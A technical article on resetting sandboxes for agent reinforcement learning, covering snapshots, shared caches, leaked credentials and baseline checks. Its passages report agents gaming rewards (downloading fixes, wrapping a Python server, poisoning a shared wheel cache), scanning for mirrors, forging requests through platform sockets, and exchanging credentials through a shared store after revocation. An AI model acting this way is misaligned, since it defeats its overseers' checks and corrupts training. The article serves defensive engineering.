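Restoring only the files or only the process memory can create a state that never existed. Suppose an agent keeps a Python session open, changes a settings file from A to B, and loads B into the session. If the operator rolls back only the files, the disk contains A while the session still uses B. If the operator rolls back only the session, its memory reflects A, but the next read of the file returns B. *DeltaBox*, a sandbox system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, therefore saves files and process memory together.

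DeltaBox saves a checkpoint when the agent's worker process has finished an action and is idle. A modified version of overlayfs makes the current upper layer read-only and places an empty one above it, without unmounting anything. Meanwhile, the worker forks, and the copy stays frozen as a template. To return to the checkpoint, DeltaBox ends the current worker, switches back to the earlier layers and forks a new worker from the template. The new worker gets its first command only after both the switch and the fork are complete, so it cannot act on the wrong files.

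This is fast because little changes between steps. In recorded searches for solutions to SWE-bench tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file-system state. The paper compares DeltaBox with two systems that save whole virtual machines:

| System | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
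| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox saves its checkpoints while the agent waits for the model, so they cause no delay. If it has already discarded the frozen template to free memory, it restores the process from a stored copy in 9.29 milliseconds. It can also fork up to 64 rollouts from one template, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each.

However, the resets being timed are not equally complete. E2B and CubeSandbox restore a virtual machine including its kernel, whereas DeltaBox restores a worker and its files inside a machine that keeps running. Its branches (the parallel attempts) share the guest kernel, the network proxy and all files outside the task's repository, and DeltaBox doesn't roll any of these back. A settings file that one branch writes to a shared home directory could therefore affect another branch. Putting the Python environment on a read-only disk reduced this risk in the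 experiments. DeltaBox also passed 61 checks of its file-layer mechanism, which covered switching layers and handling open files but not the state that branches share.

NVIDIA's *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies more because it builds on gVisor, which performs most of a kernel's work in an ordinary process. gVisor keeps the records of processes, open files and network connections in that process's memory, so the system can copy them without changing the server's kernel or having administrator rights. Each clone gets its own set of these records. The clones share memory until one of them writes to a page, a block of four kilobytes, and the system then copies that page.

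A normal fork can't do this for a complex application, because it copies only the thread that calls it. A program that relies on its background threads would hang or crash.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on chip-design software, which takes a long time to load. The time to clone a prepared session fell from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 for one design and from 185.7 seconds to 3.01 for a larger one. After working separately, six clones of the smaller design used 12.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 27.9 for six independent copies. With a second program, KLayout, they also checked that forked sessions produced the same layouts, error reports and verdicts as newly started ones. This comparison tests whether a reset affects outcomes, but it covers only one program running fixed commands, with no model choosing the actions.

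| What the operator restores | Files | Running programs | Kernel state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlayfs upper layer | All changes made through it | Not restored | Not restored |
| Disk of a virtual machine | Entire saved disk | Start again | Starts again |
| Disk and memory of a virtual machine | Entire saved disk | Restored | Restored |
| DeltaBox checkpoint | Task repository | Agent's worker restored | Shared, not restored |
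| TimeTravelContainer clone | The container's files | All copied | gVisor's records copied; the server's kernel shared |

### Restores that copy too much

Restoring memory can also duplicate values that should differ between sandboxes. If 100 microVMs start from one snapshot, they begin with the same random-number state, identifiers and network configuration.

Python's random module, for example, takes a seed from the operating system when a program first imports it, then calculates every later number from that seed. If the operator takes the snapshot after the import, all clones draw the same sequence. Python reseeds the module when a program forks, but not when a virtual machine is restored. Python also chooses a random value at startup that affects the order in which it lists the members of a set, so a test that depends on this order will give the same result in every clone.

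Such a start meets the first requirement for a correct reset because it doesn't depend on earlier episodes, but it fails the second if the designers meant the random values to vary. They may have good reasons to fix a seed, such as comparing attempts under equal conditions, but a snapshot can also fix one by accident. The attempts are then less independent than they look, and one unlucky seed can lower the rewards of a whole group.

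Brooker and colleagues, who work on AWS Lambda, describe further consequences. Clones that generate the same supposedly unique ID can corrupt a shared database or make logs misleading. Programs often wait a random time before retrying a failed request so that they don't all retry at once, but clones with the same random state retry together. In cryptography, reusing a number that a protocol requires to be unique can expose encrypted data. A full snapshot also copies any passwords and keys in memory.

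Clones can still produce the same random numbers after the kernel receives new randomness. Firecracker's guide *random for clones* explains that clones get different bytes from Linux's own generator because the kernel mixes in timer data and output from the processor. But many programs get a seed from the kernel once and then generate numbers themselves. Their saved state is the same in every clone, and the kernel can't identify which part of a program's memory holds it.

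Brooker and colleagues proposed two ways for Linux programs to detect the change. In the first, a program marks the memory that holds its random state, and the kernel erases that memory before the snapshot. When the program finds zeros there, it requests a new seed. The second is a counter that increases after a restore. Programs monitor the counter and confirm that they have updated their state, so a platform can wait for confirmation before sending any work.

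Linux solved the kernel's part of the problem first. Since version 5.18, it has reseeded its random-number generator when a virtual machine's VMGenID changes. Microsoft introduced this identifier with Windows Server 2012, and Firecracker later added support for it. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies that the identifier changes when an operator clones a virtual machine or restores an earlier state, but not when the machine is paused or rebooted. Ordinary programs still had no adequate mechanism in 2024, according to the summary of the FOSDEM talk *#snapsafety*.

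That gap has since narrowed. In January 2026, the Linux kernel patch set *ptp* (Itazuri, 2026) added a restore counter and notifications to VMClock, a virtual timekeeping device. Kernel developers have merged the patches, and Firecracker now supports the device. A program can ask Linux to notify it after a restore and then reseed itself, but the program's developers have to add this step.

Clocks need a similar correction because a restored machine may continue from the time of the snapshot, which could be days old. Secure connections can then fail because a certificate appears not to be valid yet, and a build tool that compares file dates may skip a file it should compile. The UAPI Group's specification *UAPI.13 VMClock* treats a guest's clock as unreliable after a move to another server until the guest resynchronises it. Itazuri's patches apply the same principle to snapshots.

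AWS tells its customers to create identifiers, secrets and random values only after a microVM has started. It provides a hook, which is code that runs at that point, to replace any created earlier. It also supplies a version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, modified to be safe with snapshots. For agent training, the hook would also have to reseed random number generators that aren't used for security, such as Python's random module.

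### Snapshots that were dirty when saved

Even a perfect restore of a contaminated snapshot reproduces the contamination in every episode. Environments built by agents are especially exposed because the building agent may write and run a reference solution to check that a task is solvable, then leave the files behind. A disk snapshot taken at that point would include the solution and its output, making both available to the agent in training. DSec's cleanup of the writable layer before packing is meant to prevent this. Huang and colleagues also describe a separate internal platform that checks the quality of environments before they are used in training.

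Whether deleting a file removes its data from a snapshot depends on where the file is stored. If the builder created the file in the current upper layer, deleting it removes it from the snapshot. If the file came from a lower layer, overlayfs only hides it with a whiteout, and anyone who can open the stored layers can still read it. On a disk saved block by block, deleting a file may free its blocks without erasing them. An agent with administrator rights in a microVM might then recover the contents by reading the disk device directly.

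Git histories have the same weakness. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments and searched its training records for exploits. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks (about a fifth) from the MiMo coding collection, the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch. Two other collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, had copied the projects' full histories, so a single Git command listed the commits made after the task's starting point, including the fix.

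A third collection, SWE-smith, introduced each task's bug as an uncommitted edit. As a result, `git diff` showed the agent exactly where the bug was, and `git checkout` restored the correct code. Resetting the environment with `git reset --hard` between attempts would also remove the bug, so the next agent would start with a solved task.

Zarov and colleagues now rebuild each repository so that nothing later than the task's commit is reachable, even through Git's reflog. The reflog records earlier positions and can keep a commit accessible after someone deletes its branch.

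The audit also found leftover software. One task asked agents to write a version of Redis, a database server, from scratch in Rust. An agent submitted a Rust program that did little more than start a server written in Python. The environment was supposed to prevent this, but its restricted mode for running submissions had failed without warning, and a Python interpreter remained in the image, outside the directories where the system normally looks for programs. The company's build process now removes interpreters and fails if it finds any Python executable. It checks file contents because a search by name would miss a renamed interpreter.

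To catch tampering, Zarov and colleagues compare a used sandbox with a baseline recorded at setup. These leftovers are hard to detect that way because the baseline contains them too. The builder has to check the image itself against a list of what the task forbids.

Even with a clean image, agents can get the answer from the internet. After the team removed the later commits from OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

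## Shared package caches and other stores outside the sandbox

A new sandbox can receive state from an earlier episode if both use the same store outside the sandboxes. For example, installing a package may copy a file that another sandbox downloaded or compiled hours earlier. The file survives when the operator deletes the earlier sandbox or discards its overlayfs layer because it is stored outside both.

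Residue passes through a shared store only if an earlier episode adds or changes an entry and a later request matches that entry while it still exists. The risk therefore depends on who can write to the store, which keys identify its entries, and when those entries expire. The table shows the usual arrangement for each store.

| Store | Who writes to it | Key | When entries go |
|---|---|---|---|
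| Image cache on a server | The server's container software | Tag or digest | When disk space runs low |
| pip cache (Python) | pip, inside the sandbox | Download address | No automatic removal of compiled packages |
| npm cache (JavaScript) | npm, inside the sandbox | Download address, linked to a hash of the contents | No automatic removal |
| Cargo home (Rust) | Cargo, inside the sandbox | Registry, name and version | After one to three months without use, in recent versions |
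| Compiler cache | The compiler's wrapper program, inside the sandbox | Hash of source code and settings | When the cache reaches its size limit |
| Package mirror | The mirror, often in response to a request | Name and version | Set by the operator |
| Tool-result cache | The training software | Task and earlier tool calls | When the cache exceeds its budget |

### Image digests and tags

Agents can't normally write to a server's image cache. The server's container software downloads images into the cache from a registry, a service that distributes images, and stores each sandbox's changes in that sandbox's own layer.

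Requesting an image by tag can still cause problems. A tag can move to a new build, as in the warm-pool example, while a digest changes whenever the image's contents change. If servers accept any cached image with the right tag, two of them can run different builds under the same tag because they downloaded the image on different days.

At Amazon, when a request names an image by tag, the server checks the registry for a newer build so that security fixes take effect. When a request uses a digest, the server doesn't need this check and downloads the image only if it has no copy. If someone moves a tag during a training episode, the agent may work in the old build while the grading sandbox tests its patch in the new one. Naming images by digest, as Yan and colleagues did, prevents this mismatch.

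A digest identifies an image but doesn't keep it available. In earlier benchmark runs at Amazon, sandboxes failed to start because a base image had expired from the registry. The team rebuilt the image, switched to a digest and extended the registry's retention period. A moved tag is harder to notice than an expired image because it can change results without causing an error.

### Package and compiler caches

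pip, npm and Cargo normally keep their caches in the sandbox's home directory, where they disappear with the sandbox. To avoid repeated downloads, an operator may mount one directory from the server into many sandboxes. If that mount is writable, any agent can change what the others install.

The tools protect their cache entries to different degrees. npm checks a package against its hash when reading it from the cache, and treats a damaged file as missing. pip reuses a package it compiled earlier if the source archive's address and the Python version match, even if compiler settings in environment variables have changed. Cargo checks a downloaded archive against the hash in the project's lock file, but then compiles from an unpacked copy that it doesn't check again, so an edit to that copy would affect later builds.

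A hash in a cache key doesn't always verify the contents of the entry. ccache, a cache for C and C++ compilers, calculates its keys from the source code, the compiler options and, by default, the compiler's size and modification time. A later build can use the key to check that its inputs match, but not that the stored output came from those inputs. With a hash of the output, such as an image digest, a program can check the file itself, provided that it gets the correct hash from somewhere the agent can't change.

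Suppose a project needs version 1.4 of a Python package called `fastparse`, which contains C code. The operator mounts a writable directory, `/wheels`, in every sandbox and tells pip to look there for compiled packages (wheels). A wheel's file name includes the package's name and version, the Python version and the type of machine, but does not identify the source code it was built from.

In the first episode, the agent has to fix a crash in the project. Instead of fixing the project's code, it changes the C code of `fastparse`, compiles the package and saves the wheel in `/wheels`. The operator deletes the sandbox, but the wheel remains. In the second episode, a new sandbox installs `fastparse` 1.4 from that wheel, which contains the altered code. If the grading sandbox installs its dependencies in the same way, an empty patch can pass. In a different project that relies on the package's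 original behaviour, a correct patch could fail.

| Design choice | Result in the second episode |
|---|---|
| Request for exactly version 1.4 | pip installs the altered package, which still has that version number |
| Key that includes a hash of the source and build settings | The altered package has a different key, so pip compiles the original |
| Check against the hash of an approved wheel | pip rejects the altered wheel |
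| Read-only mount | The first agent couldn't save its wheel, so pip uses the approved one |
| Separate copy of the directory for each sandbox | The altered wheel disappeared with the first sandbox |

The source hash prevents accidental mix-ups, but an agent with write access could still save a file under the expected key. A read-only mount prevents both, but a trusted job has to fill the cache beforehand, and some tools fail or run more slowly if they can't write to their own directories.

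DeepSeek's DSec avoids this drawback for its toolkits because a tool writes to the sandbox's own overlayfs layer, not to the shared read-only layers. When developers update a toolkit, they publish a new layer and leave the old one unchanged. Because 67.8% of sandboxes needed at least one task workspace or toolkit besides the base image, sharing layers saves Huang and colleagues a lot of copying without giving agents a shared place to write. The same design would suit a package cache.

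Other systems give each sandbox private space. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, creates a new sandbox for every attempt and reads image data from shared storage. It writes temporary files from unpacking packages to a memory-backed directory, which Kubernetes deletes with the sandbox. *SWE-MiniSandbox* stores prepared environments as compressed archives and unpacks one into a separate directory for each task. Each environment typically takes about 100 megabytes of storage, and an agent's edits don't reach the archive.

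The strictest published rules apply to builds for grading. When agents at General Reasoning write a Rust program, Zarov and colleagues compile it with a new, empty Cargo home and a new target directory, where Cargo keeps compiled code. Both must be new because an old Cargo home could supply edited source files or settings that replace the compiler, and an old target directory could supply a library compiled from edited source.

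The build also runs offline, with a fixed compiler version and without the agent's environment variables. Dependencies may come only from the project itself or from stored copies whose fingerprints the operator has recorded. These rules mainly stop agents from passing off existing software as their own work, but they also keep out cached results from earlier builds. The drawback is that every build has to start from scratch.

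Even a cache with only correct entries can affect a task with a tight time limit, because it makes later builds faster.

### Package mirrors

A package mirror is a server that keeps copies of packages from a public registry. Sandboxes can usually download from it but not upload to it. But many mirrors fetch a package when someone first requests it, so an episode can change what the mirror holds without write access.

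This is mostly harmless, since the main Python and JavaScript registries don't let a publisher replace the files of a released version. A request without a version number is less predictable because it returns the newest release listed on the mirror. A task tested in March may therefore install a different version of a library in June. The starting state then no longer follows the distribution that the designers intended, even though no earlier episode caused the change.

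A mirror can also hold the answer to a task. Agents at DeepSeek scanned the network for reachable mirrors and installed newer releases of packages to look for the feature they had to write. Zarov and colleagues found that the public mirror for the Go language serves any later commit of a task's repository as if it were a package version. Copies of the repository under other owners' names carry the same version tags. Allowing or blocking whole servers is too coarse, so the team's rules block the repository and its copies before allowing other Go packages.

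The rules also have to be enforced outside the sandbox. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes another training system for coding agents, points out that an agent can see and remove proxy settings stored in environment variables. The system therefore blocks direct connections at the network level and leaves open a package proxy that requires authentication. According to *Arctic-SWE*, the coding-tool company Cursor adopted similar network rules and also hid later Git history, after which its own model's SWE-bench Pro score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

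Amazon's templates for software-engineering tasks block all outgoing connections, so sandboxes can't use a mirror. This closes the route but changes the outcome of tests that need the network, as runs with the known-correct patches showed. Mirrors also have to be reliable. Huang and colleagues warn that an outage can make agents fail tasks and corrupt their rewards. DeepSeek runs several instances of each mirror so that the others can take over if one fails.

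### Cached tool results

An operator can also cache the output of an agent's commands. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cache for training, where several attempts at one task often begin with the same steps, such as building the code.

TVCACHE reuses a tool call's result only if that call and the whole sequence of calls before it match a stored sequence for the same task. A cache that matched only the latest command would return wrong results. For example, if an agent displays `foo.py`, edits it and displays it again, the two display commands are identical, but the second must show the edit. TVCACHE stores the sequences as a branching graph that attempts share, including attempts in later rounds of training.

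If only the first part of a sequence matches, TVCACHE looks for a saved sandbox at the last matching step and runs the remaining calls in a copy of it. If no saved sandbox exists, it runs the whole sequence in a new one. To limit storage, it saves a sandbox after a call only if repeating the call would take longer than saving and restoring a snapshot.

Kumar and colleagues report hit rates of up to 70% and a reduction in the median time per tool call of up to 6.9 times, but these figures come from different tasks. The high hit rate comes from questions about videos, where every attempt has to start with the same two calls. The largest reduction comes from command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, where few calls were hits:

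| Model and task difficulty | Average hit rate | Median seconds per call, without and with TVCACHE | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, easy | 20.2% | 8.67 → 1.40 | 6.2× |
| 4 billion parameters, medium | 14.2% | 18.68 → 2.70 | 6.9× |
| 14 billion parameters, easy | 25.3% | 8.07 → 2.35 | 3.4× |
| 14 billion parameters, medium | 16.7% | 36.23 → 6.53 | 5.5× |

The largest speedup occurred with the lowest hit rate, 14%. At that rate, the median call is a miss, so reused results can't explain the speedup. Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the gain on these tasks to a warm pool of sandboxes that TVCACHE creates in advance.

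For database queries, they calculate an expected speedup of 2.9 times, based on a 33.1% hit rate and a cache hit taking 6.5 milliseconds instead of 56.6. But two thirds of the calls still take the full time, so the average is about 40 milliseconds. That is a speedup of only 1.4 times, before adding the time spent on failed lookups.

The paper says that matching histories guarantee identical states. To see when this holds, let *s*ⱼ be the sandbox's state after the *j*th call, *c*ⱼ the call itself, and *w*ⱼ everything else that can influence it, such as the time, replies from the network and random numbers. Then

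*s*ⱼ = F(*s*ⱼ₋₁, *c*ⱼ, *w*ⱼ).

Two attempts with the same starting state and the same calls reach the same state only if differences in *w* have no effect. These differences don't affect reading a file from an otherwise idle sandbox, but they can affect installing the newest version of a package, because the version depends on the date. A query to a server the agent has just started may succeed or fail depending on how long the model took to write the query, and the history doesn't record that delay.

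The formal proof in *TVCACHE* covers only whether the cache can ignore read-only calls. It assumes that a call's output depends only on the sandbox's state and the call's arguments, and that developers have correctly marked the calls that change nothing. By default, the system treats every call as if it might change state, which is the safe choice for shell commands.

For the command-line tasks, TVCACHE copies a sandbox with Docker's commit function, then restores the environment variables and working directory. Docker's commit saves files but not running processes or mounted directories. If an agent starts a database in its second call and another attempt resumes from a copy made after the third, the database won't be running even though the history shows that it was started. TVCACHE also leaves the container running while it makes the copy, so the copy may include a partly written file.

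Reuse can also make one chance result count many times. Suppose a test fails at random in 10% of runs and eight attempts reach it after identical calls. The chance that all eight record a failure is one in 100 million if each attempt runs the test, but one in ten if the other seven reuse the first attempt's stored result.

Kumar and colleagues found that average rewards followed similar curves with and without the cache. This makes large, frequent errors unlikely in the tasks they tested, but a few wrong results could leave the average almost unchanged. Rerunning a sample of cached calls and comparing the outputs would test the guarantee more directly.

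DeepSeek's earlier training system reused tool results more narrowly. When a job lost its GPUs, the agent's program stopped but its sandbox survived. On restart, the program read the results of completed commands from its command log instead of running them again. The results went back to the same episode, whose sandbox already contained the effects of those commands, so they didn't pass state to another episode. DeepSeek has since moved the agent's program out of the GPU job, which makes this replay unnecessary.

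### Documented cases

The clearest cases of caches carrying state between jobs come from continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each change to a project. GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, lets jobs save downloaded packages for later jobs. Projects often include a hash of their lock file in the cache key. Khan explains in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* that a lookup may also accept an entry that matches only part of the key. The key is therefore only a name for the entry, although the hash makes it look as if it identifies the contents.

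In May 2026, an attacker used a cache shared between jobs to compromise TanStack Router, an open-source JavaScript library. According to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*, a job that ran an outsider's code saved a tampered package store, and the project's release job later restored it. The attacker's code then ran with the release job's permissions. Starting each job on a clean machine would not have prevented the attack.

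In June, GitHub made the cache read-only for jobs triggered by untrusted events. In September, it added a control that lets projects restrict a job's access to the cache (Gooding, 2026, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*). Both measures limit which jobs can write to the cache instead of relying on better keys.

The same division applies to training. An agent's sandbox runs untrusted code, and the grading sandbox determines the reward, so grading should not read from a cache that agents can write to.

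There is no published figure for how often shared caches carry state between training episodes. The closest count is from Zarov and colleagues, who fixed faults in 24 environments where agents interfered with one another through shared paths, counters or grading programs. Their agents work in teams that share files within an episode, so the count is weak evidence about separate episodes. An operator could measure the rate by recording which episode wrote each cache entry and which later episodes read it.

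## Credentials that survive or are copied

Deleting a password, private key or access token from a sandbox does not end the access it gives. The service that accepts the credential normally checks only its value, so a copy works as well as the original. If an agent saves a token in a writable package cache that outlasts its sandbox, an agent in a later episode can use the copy until the token expires or its issuer revokes it. Resetting a credential therefore requires a change outside the sandbox.

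Copies of credentials can also leave the container through a command's output. The trainer passes this output to the model and usually records it, so a command that prints a token usually puts a copy in the training records. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a partial remedy in which the training software replaces secret values with names or hashes when it records the final state of an episode.

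### Expiry and revocation

Expiry alone can leave a token valid long after its episode ends, because episodes vary so much in length. Huang and colleagues found that the median container at DeepSeek lasted 17.4 minutes, but more than one in a hundred lasted over three hours. A three-hour token would cover most episodes, but it would keep working for about two hours and forty minutes after a median one. An operator can avoid this by revoking the token when the episode ends, or by issuing tokens that last a few minutes and having a process outside the sandbox renew them.

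A token is harder to revoke when several sandboxes share it. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) points out that a shared token is either valid or revoked for all its users at once. Revoking it after one episode would break every other episode that still needs it. In one of Ghosh's tasks, an agent replacing a leaked key in a simulated cloud faces the same difficulty and has to check each service that uses the old key before revoking it. If each sandbox has its own credential, the operator can revoke one without affecting the others.

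A network connection can stay open after the policy that allowed it has changed. Preparing a sandbox at General Reasoning sometimes requires more network access than the agent should have, so the environment switches to a stricter policy before the agent's first command. As part of the switch, Zarov and colleagues close every connection opened under the old policy, because a download in progress could otherwise continue.

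### Routes to a later episode

| Where the credential is | After the operator starts a new sandbox | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| File in the home directory | Gone, unless the directory is shared | Revocation or expiry, if the agent could have copied it |
| Environment variable | Gone, unless the trainer sets it again | Revocation or expiry; a new value for each sandbox |
| Image | Present again | Revocation, then a new image without it |
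| Memory snapshot | Present again after each restore | Revocation; new credentials issued after the restore |
| Cloud metadata service | Available again on the same machine | A network block, and expiry of any copies |

Git, package managers and cloud command-line tools often save login details in the home directory. When a container is reused in place, these files carry over to the next episode if the cleanup skips that directory, as agent-sandbox's recycling mode does by default. Sandman checks reused grading sandboxes more thoroughly and can remove the local copy of a credential, but this doesn't revoke the credential.

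Programs inherit environment variables from the shell that starts them, so a token stored in one of those variables also reaches tests, build scripts and any programs they start. If the trainer gives every sandbox the same token, it will be present again even after a perfect reset.

Environment variables can also reveal where a credential might be useful. By default, Kubernetes gives new containers variables that list the names and addresses of internal services. Yan and colleagues estimated that this added about 23,400 variables to each container in their part of the cluster. They turned the feature off because it slowed commands down. Doing so also hides these names and addresses from agents.

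An agent can also get credentials from the metadata service, even if none were left behind. Cloud providers run this small web service for each rented machine, and programs on the machine can request temporary credentials from it without a password. These credentials carry the machine's permissions, which may be much broader than an agent needs. Deleting a sandbox doesn't remove this access, since the next container on the same machine can make the same request.

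### Secrets in public images

A credential can enter an image when a developer adds a settings file containing a token, or when a build command generates a private key. Every sandbox started from that image receives the credential, and removing the file in a later layer only hides it. Naming images by digest prevents unexpected changes, but it also keeps an image with a leaked secret in use until someone selects a new image.

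Dahlmanns and colleagues searched 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the largest public image registry, and from privately run registries that anyone could reach over the internet. After filtering, they found secrets in 8.5% of the images, totaling 52,107 different private keys and 3,158 secrets for online services such as cloud platforms.

Most of the work was removing false matches, such as a sample Amazon key from a library's documentation that appeared 291,949 times. The researchers didn't try the online-service secrets, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how many still worked. The evidence is stronger for the private keys, because internet scans found 275,269 hosts that used one of 740 leaked keys to prove their identity.

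Nearly all the secrets were in files, but matches in environment variables were much more likely to be real. For cloud services, 67 of 84 distinct matches in variables passed the filters, compared with 2,880 of 74,460 in files. Checking an image's variables is therefore an easy first step, though it would miss most secrets.

A later study, *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026), covers the 52,895 images on which the most downloads depend. TruffleHog, a program that searches for secrets, flagged 76.9% of them. The researchers checked 1,100 randomly chosen matches by hand, and only three looked like working credentials: a service-account key, a key that identifies an SSH server, and an access token that an application had written to its log. About 60% of the matches were package checksums and operating-system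 data.

The sample implies that about 13,000 of TruffleHog's 4.9 million matches might be real, though some may be copies of the same secret. The sample does not show what share of images contain a working credential. Another program, Dockle, flagged a credential in an environment variable or file in 19.5% of the images, but the hand check didn't cover these results.

The 8.5% and 76.9% figures don't show that leaks became more common, because the studies chose their images differently and the second figure includes false matches. Neither study sampled images made for agent training, where a mistake in one image could spread further. For example, DeepSeek's microVMs used only two base images for 53,590 task workspaces in one week. Dahlmanns and colleagues traced only 95 private keys and 19 online-service secrets to base images.

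### What Sandman and DSec restrict

Kubernetes normally gives each container a service-account token, which lets programs in it call the cluster's management interface. Sandman's sandboxes don't have this token. Sandman's own account can create and delete sandboxes, so an agent that obtained that account's credential could interfere with other episodes.

Sandman also requires a separate token for each sandbox, on every call except health checks. When Sandman reuses a grading sandbox eight times, one token covers all nine gradings unless the operator replaces it between uses. The service keeps no request logs, so the team can't check afterwards whether anyone misused a token.

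Such a rule can fail if it has exceptions. In an earlier training comparison, only the pool's grading sandboxes required tokens. When the pool returned certain errors, the trainer created sandboxes directly, so 2,361 gradings (4.3%) ran without a token.

Sandman's outbound guard, a set of network rules inside the sandbox, blocks access to the metadata service. On Amazon's cloud, a program first requests a session token from this service, then uses it to request the machine's credentials. The hop limit setting caps how many network steps the reply with the token can travel. A container usually adds a step, so a limit of one keeps the reply from reaching the container.

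Amazon's training machines had a hop limit of two, and Yan and colleagues confirmed that sandboxes without the guard could get session tokens. They deliberately did not test whether a sandbox could then obtain credentials. The first two of the four production campaigns ran without the guard and accounted for about 293,000 of the 3.13 million sandboxes. The later two had the guard, but the hop limit is unchanged and other workloads without the guard remain exposed.

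The guard on outgoing traffic has to be in place before the agent starts. A separate setup container installs the rules, and the agent can't change them even though it has administrator rights in its own container. With this guard and a similar one for incoming traffic, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

A sandbox can be labeled as having no outbound access without having the network rules that block it. In one check, six sandboxes with this label all reached the internet, because the software that created them had applied the label without installing the rules. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the rules.

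DeepSeek's DSec limits permissions through accounts. Its access-management system checks every request to create or delete a sandbox or to change a user's limits. Agents can have their own accounts and can pass on only the permissions they already have. The trainer controls sandboxes from trusted servers on a separate network, so it doesn't need to put its own credentials inside the sandboxes.

Agents that build environments have separate accounts from agents in training. This does not help if a builder leaves its credential in an image, because anyone who finds the credential can act as the builder. Preventing this depends on removing the credential during cleanup, before DSec packs the image.

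Some access requires no credential. Agents at DeepSeek tried to forge user requests by sending messages to a socket, a local communication channel through which the platform runs commands in the sandbox. Revoking a token would not stop this. DSec now restricts access to these sockets with AppArmor, a Linux security feature that applies even to processes with administrator rights.

### How often credentials reach another episode

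No published study has measured how often credentials survive a reset in agent training. A direct test would place a harmless token in a sandbox, reset the sandbox, and then check whether the next episode can find a copy of the token and whether the service still accepts it. The two results could differ because a reset might delete every copy in the sandbox while a copy elsewhere still works.

The audit at General Reasoning gives limited reassurance. Zarov and colleagues reviewed 147 environments repeatedly during training, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. They saw internal service names in environment variables and agents probing the platform in 25 environments, but "found no case in which an agent obtained credentials". However, the searches they list were for signs of cheating, such as reading grading files or downloading solutions, and none was specific to credentials, so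 they could have missed an agent that read a token without using it.

Ghosh's experiment shows that an agent can easily come across a secret during ordinary work. Three of Anthropic's Claude models attempted the key-replacement task, whose rules forbade opening other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 episodes, the agent opened a forbidden file because it searched the whole repository for the leaked key, and the search opened every file.

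In another 24 episodes, the instructions repeated the rule at that step and explained that filtering the search results did not make the search acceptable, and no agent opened the file. The experiment covers one task, with secrets planted deliberately, and it measures whether agents opened a file, not whether they used its contents. Even so, an operator can't assume that agents won't read a leftover credential just because the task gives them no reason to look for it.

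Agents have also passed credentials on deliberately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that sandboxes meant to be isolated shared a package store, which agents used to exchange information. Scientific American reports that they shared credentials there over several weeks. OpenAI removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the store and revoked the agents' credentials, but the agents found another way to exchange messages through the rebuilt store. Revoking the old credentials ended the access they gave, but agents could still share new ones.

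## Comparing a used sandbox with its clean baseline

Before reusing a sandbox, an operator has to know what the last use changed. The operator can record the sandbox's clean state, called the baseline, and compare the sandbox with it after each use. Git can make this comparison only for files in a repository. Amazon's Sandman extends it to other parts of the sandbox, and General Reasoning uses a similar comparison to detect tampering. Software researchers developed the same method earlier to find tests that interfere with one another.

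### Sandman's check

Sandman's check applies only to grading sandboxes and works as follows:

1. When Sandman creates a grading sandbox, execd, a small program that runs inside it, records the baseline.
2. The trainer applies a patch and runs the tests.
3. Sandman compares the current state with the baseline.
4. If something differs, Sandman tries to restore it and then compares again.
5. If the state now matches, the sandbox can serve another grading of the same task. If the restoration or the second comparison fails, Sandman deletes the sandbox, and the next grading gets a new one.

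The limit of eight reuses caps how many later gradings a missed change can affect.

| Part of the sandbox | What the check covers | What it leaves out by default |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Changes to files, Git hooks and settings | – |
| Installed packages | Package metadata, path files, files near the top of the directory tree | Files more than two levels deep |
| System, home and temporary directories | Selected files | All other files |
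| Running state | Environment variables, time zone, processes | Shared memory |

Package metadata are the files that record a package's name, version and contents. Path files list extra directories where Python looks for modules.

If a test run rewrites a data file several directories deep in an installed library, the default check misses the change because the library's metadata stay the same. Later gradings then use the altered file. An optional deep mode covers such files and shared memory. Neither mode checks directory permissions, extended attributes (extra labels attached to files) or access control lists, which grant rights to particular users. These gaps probably matter less, because code in Amazon's sandboxes runs with administrator rights, which override most permission settings.

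The comparison can find programs that a simpler reset misses. execd stops a command by ending the command's process group, a set of processes that the system can stop together. A background program can leave the group by starting its own session. In tests by Yan and colleagues, a program that did this kept running until the comparison detected it and the restoration step ended it.

An early version of Sandman recorded only whether each file was marked as modified, so it missed further edits to files already marked as modified in the image. It could also restore the wrong version of a file. The baseline now includes fingerprints of file contents, and Sandman restores the exact bytes.

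Recording the baseline took 0.4–0.8 seconds and used at most 64 MiB. The median check took 0.23–0.51 seconds, depending on the study. Checks run before the next request for the sandbox, so they don't lengthen the wait for grading.

Comparing a sandbox with its baseline cannot detect a fault that is also in the baseline, so the sandbox with defective testing software passed the check each time. Sandman therefore also uses test results, retiring a sandbox if it returns no verdict or if its verdict differs from an earlier one on the same patch and tests.

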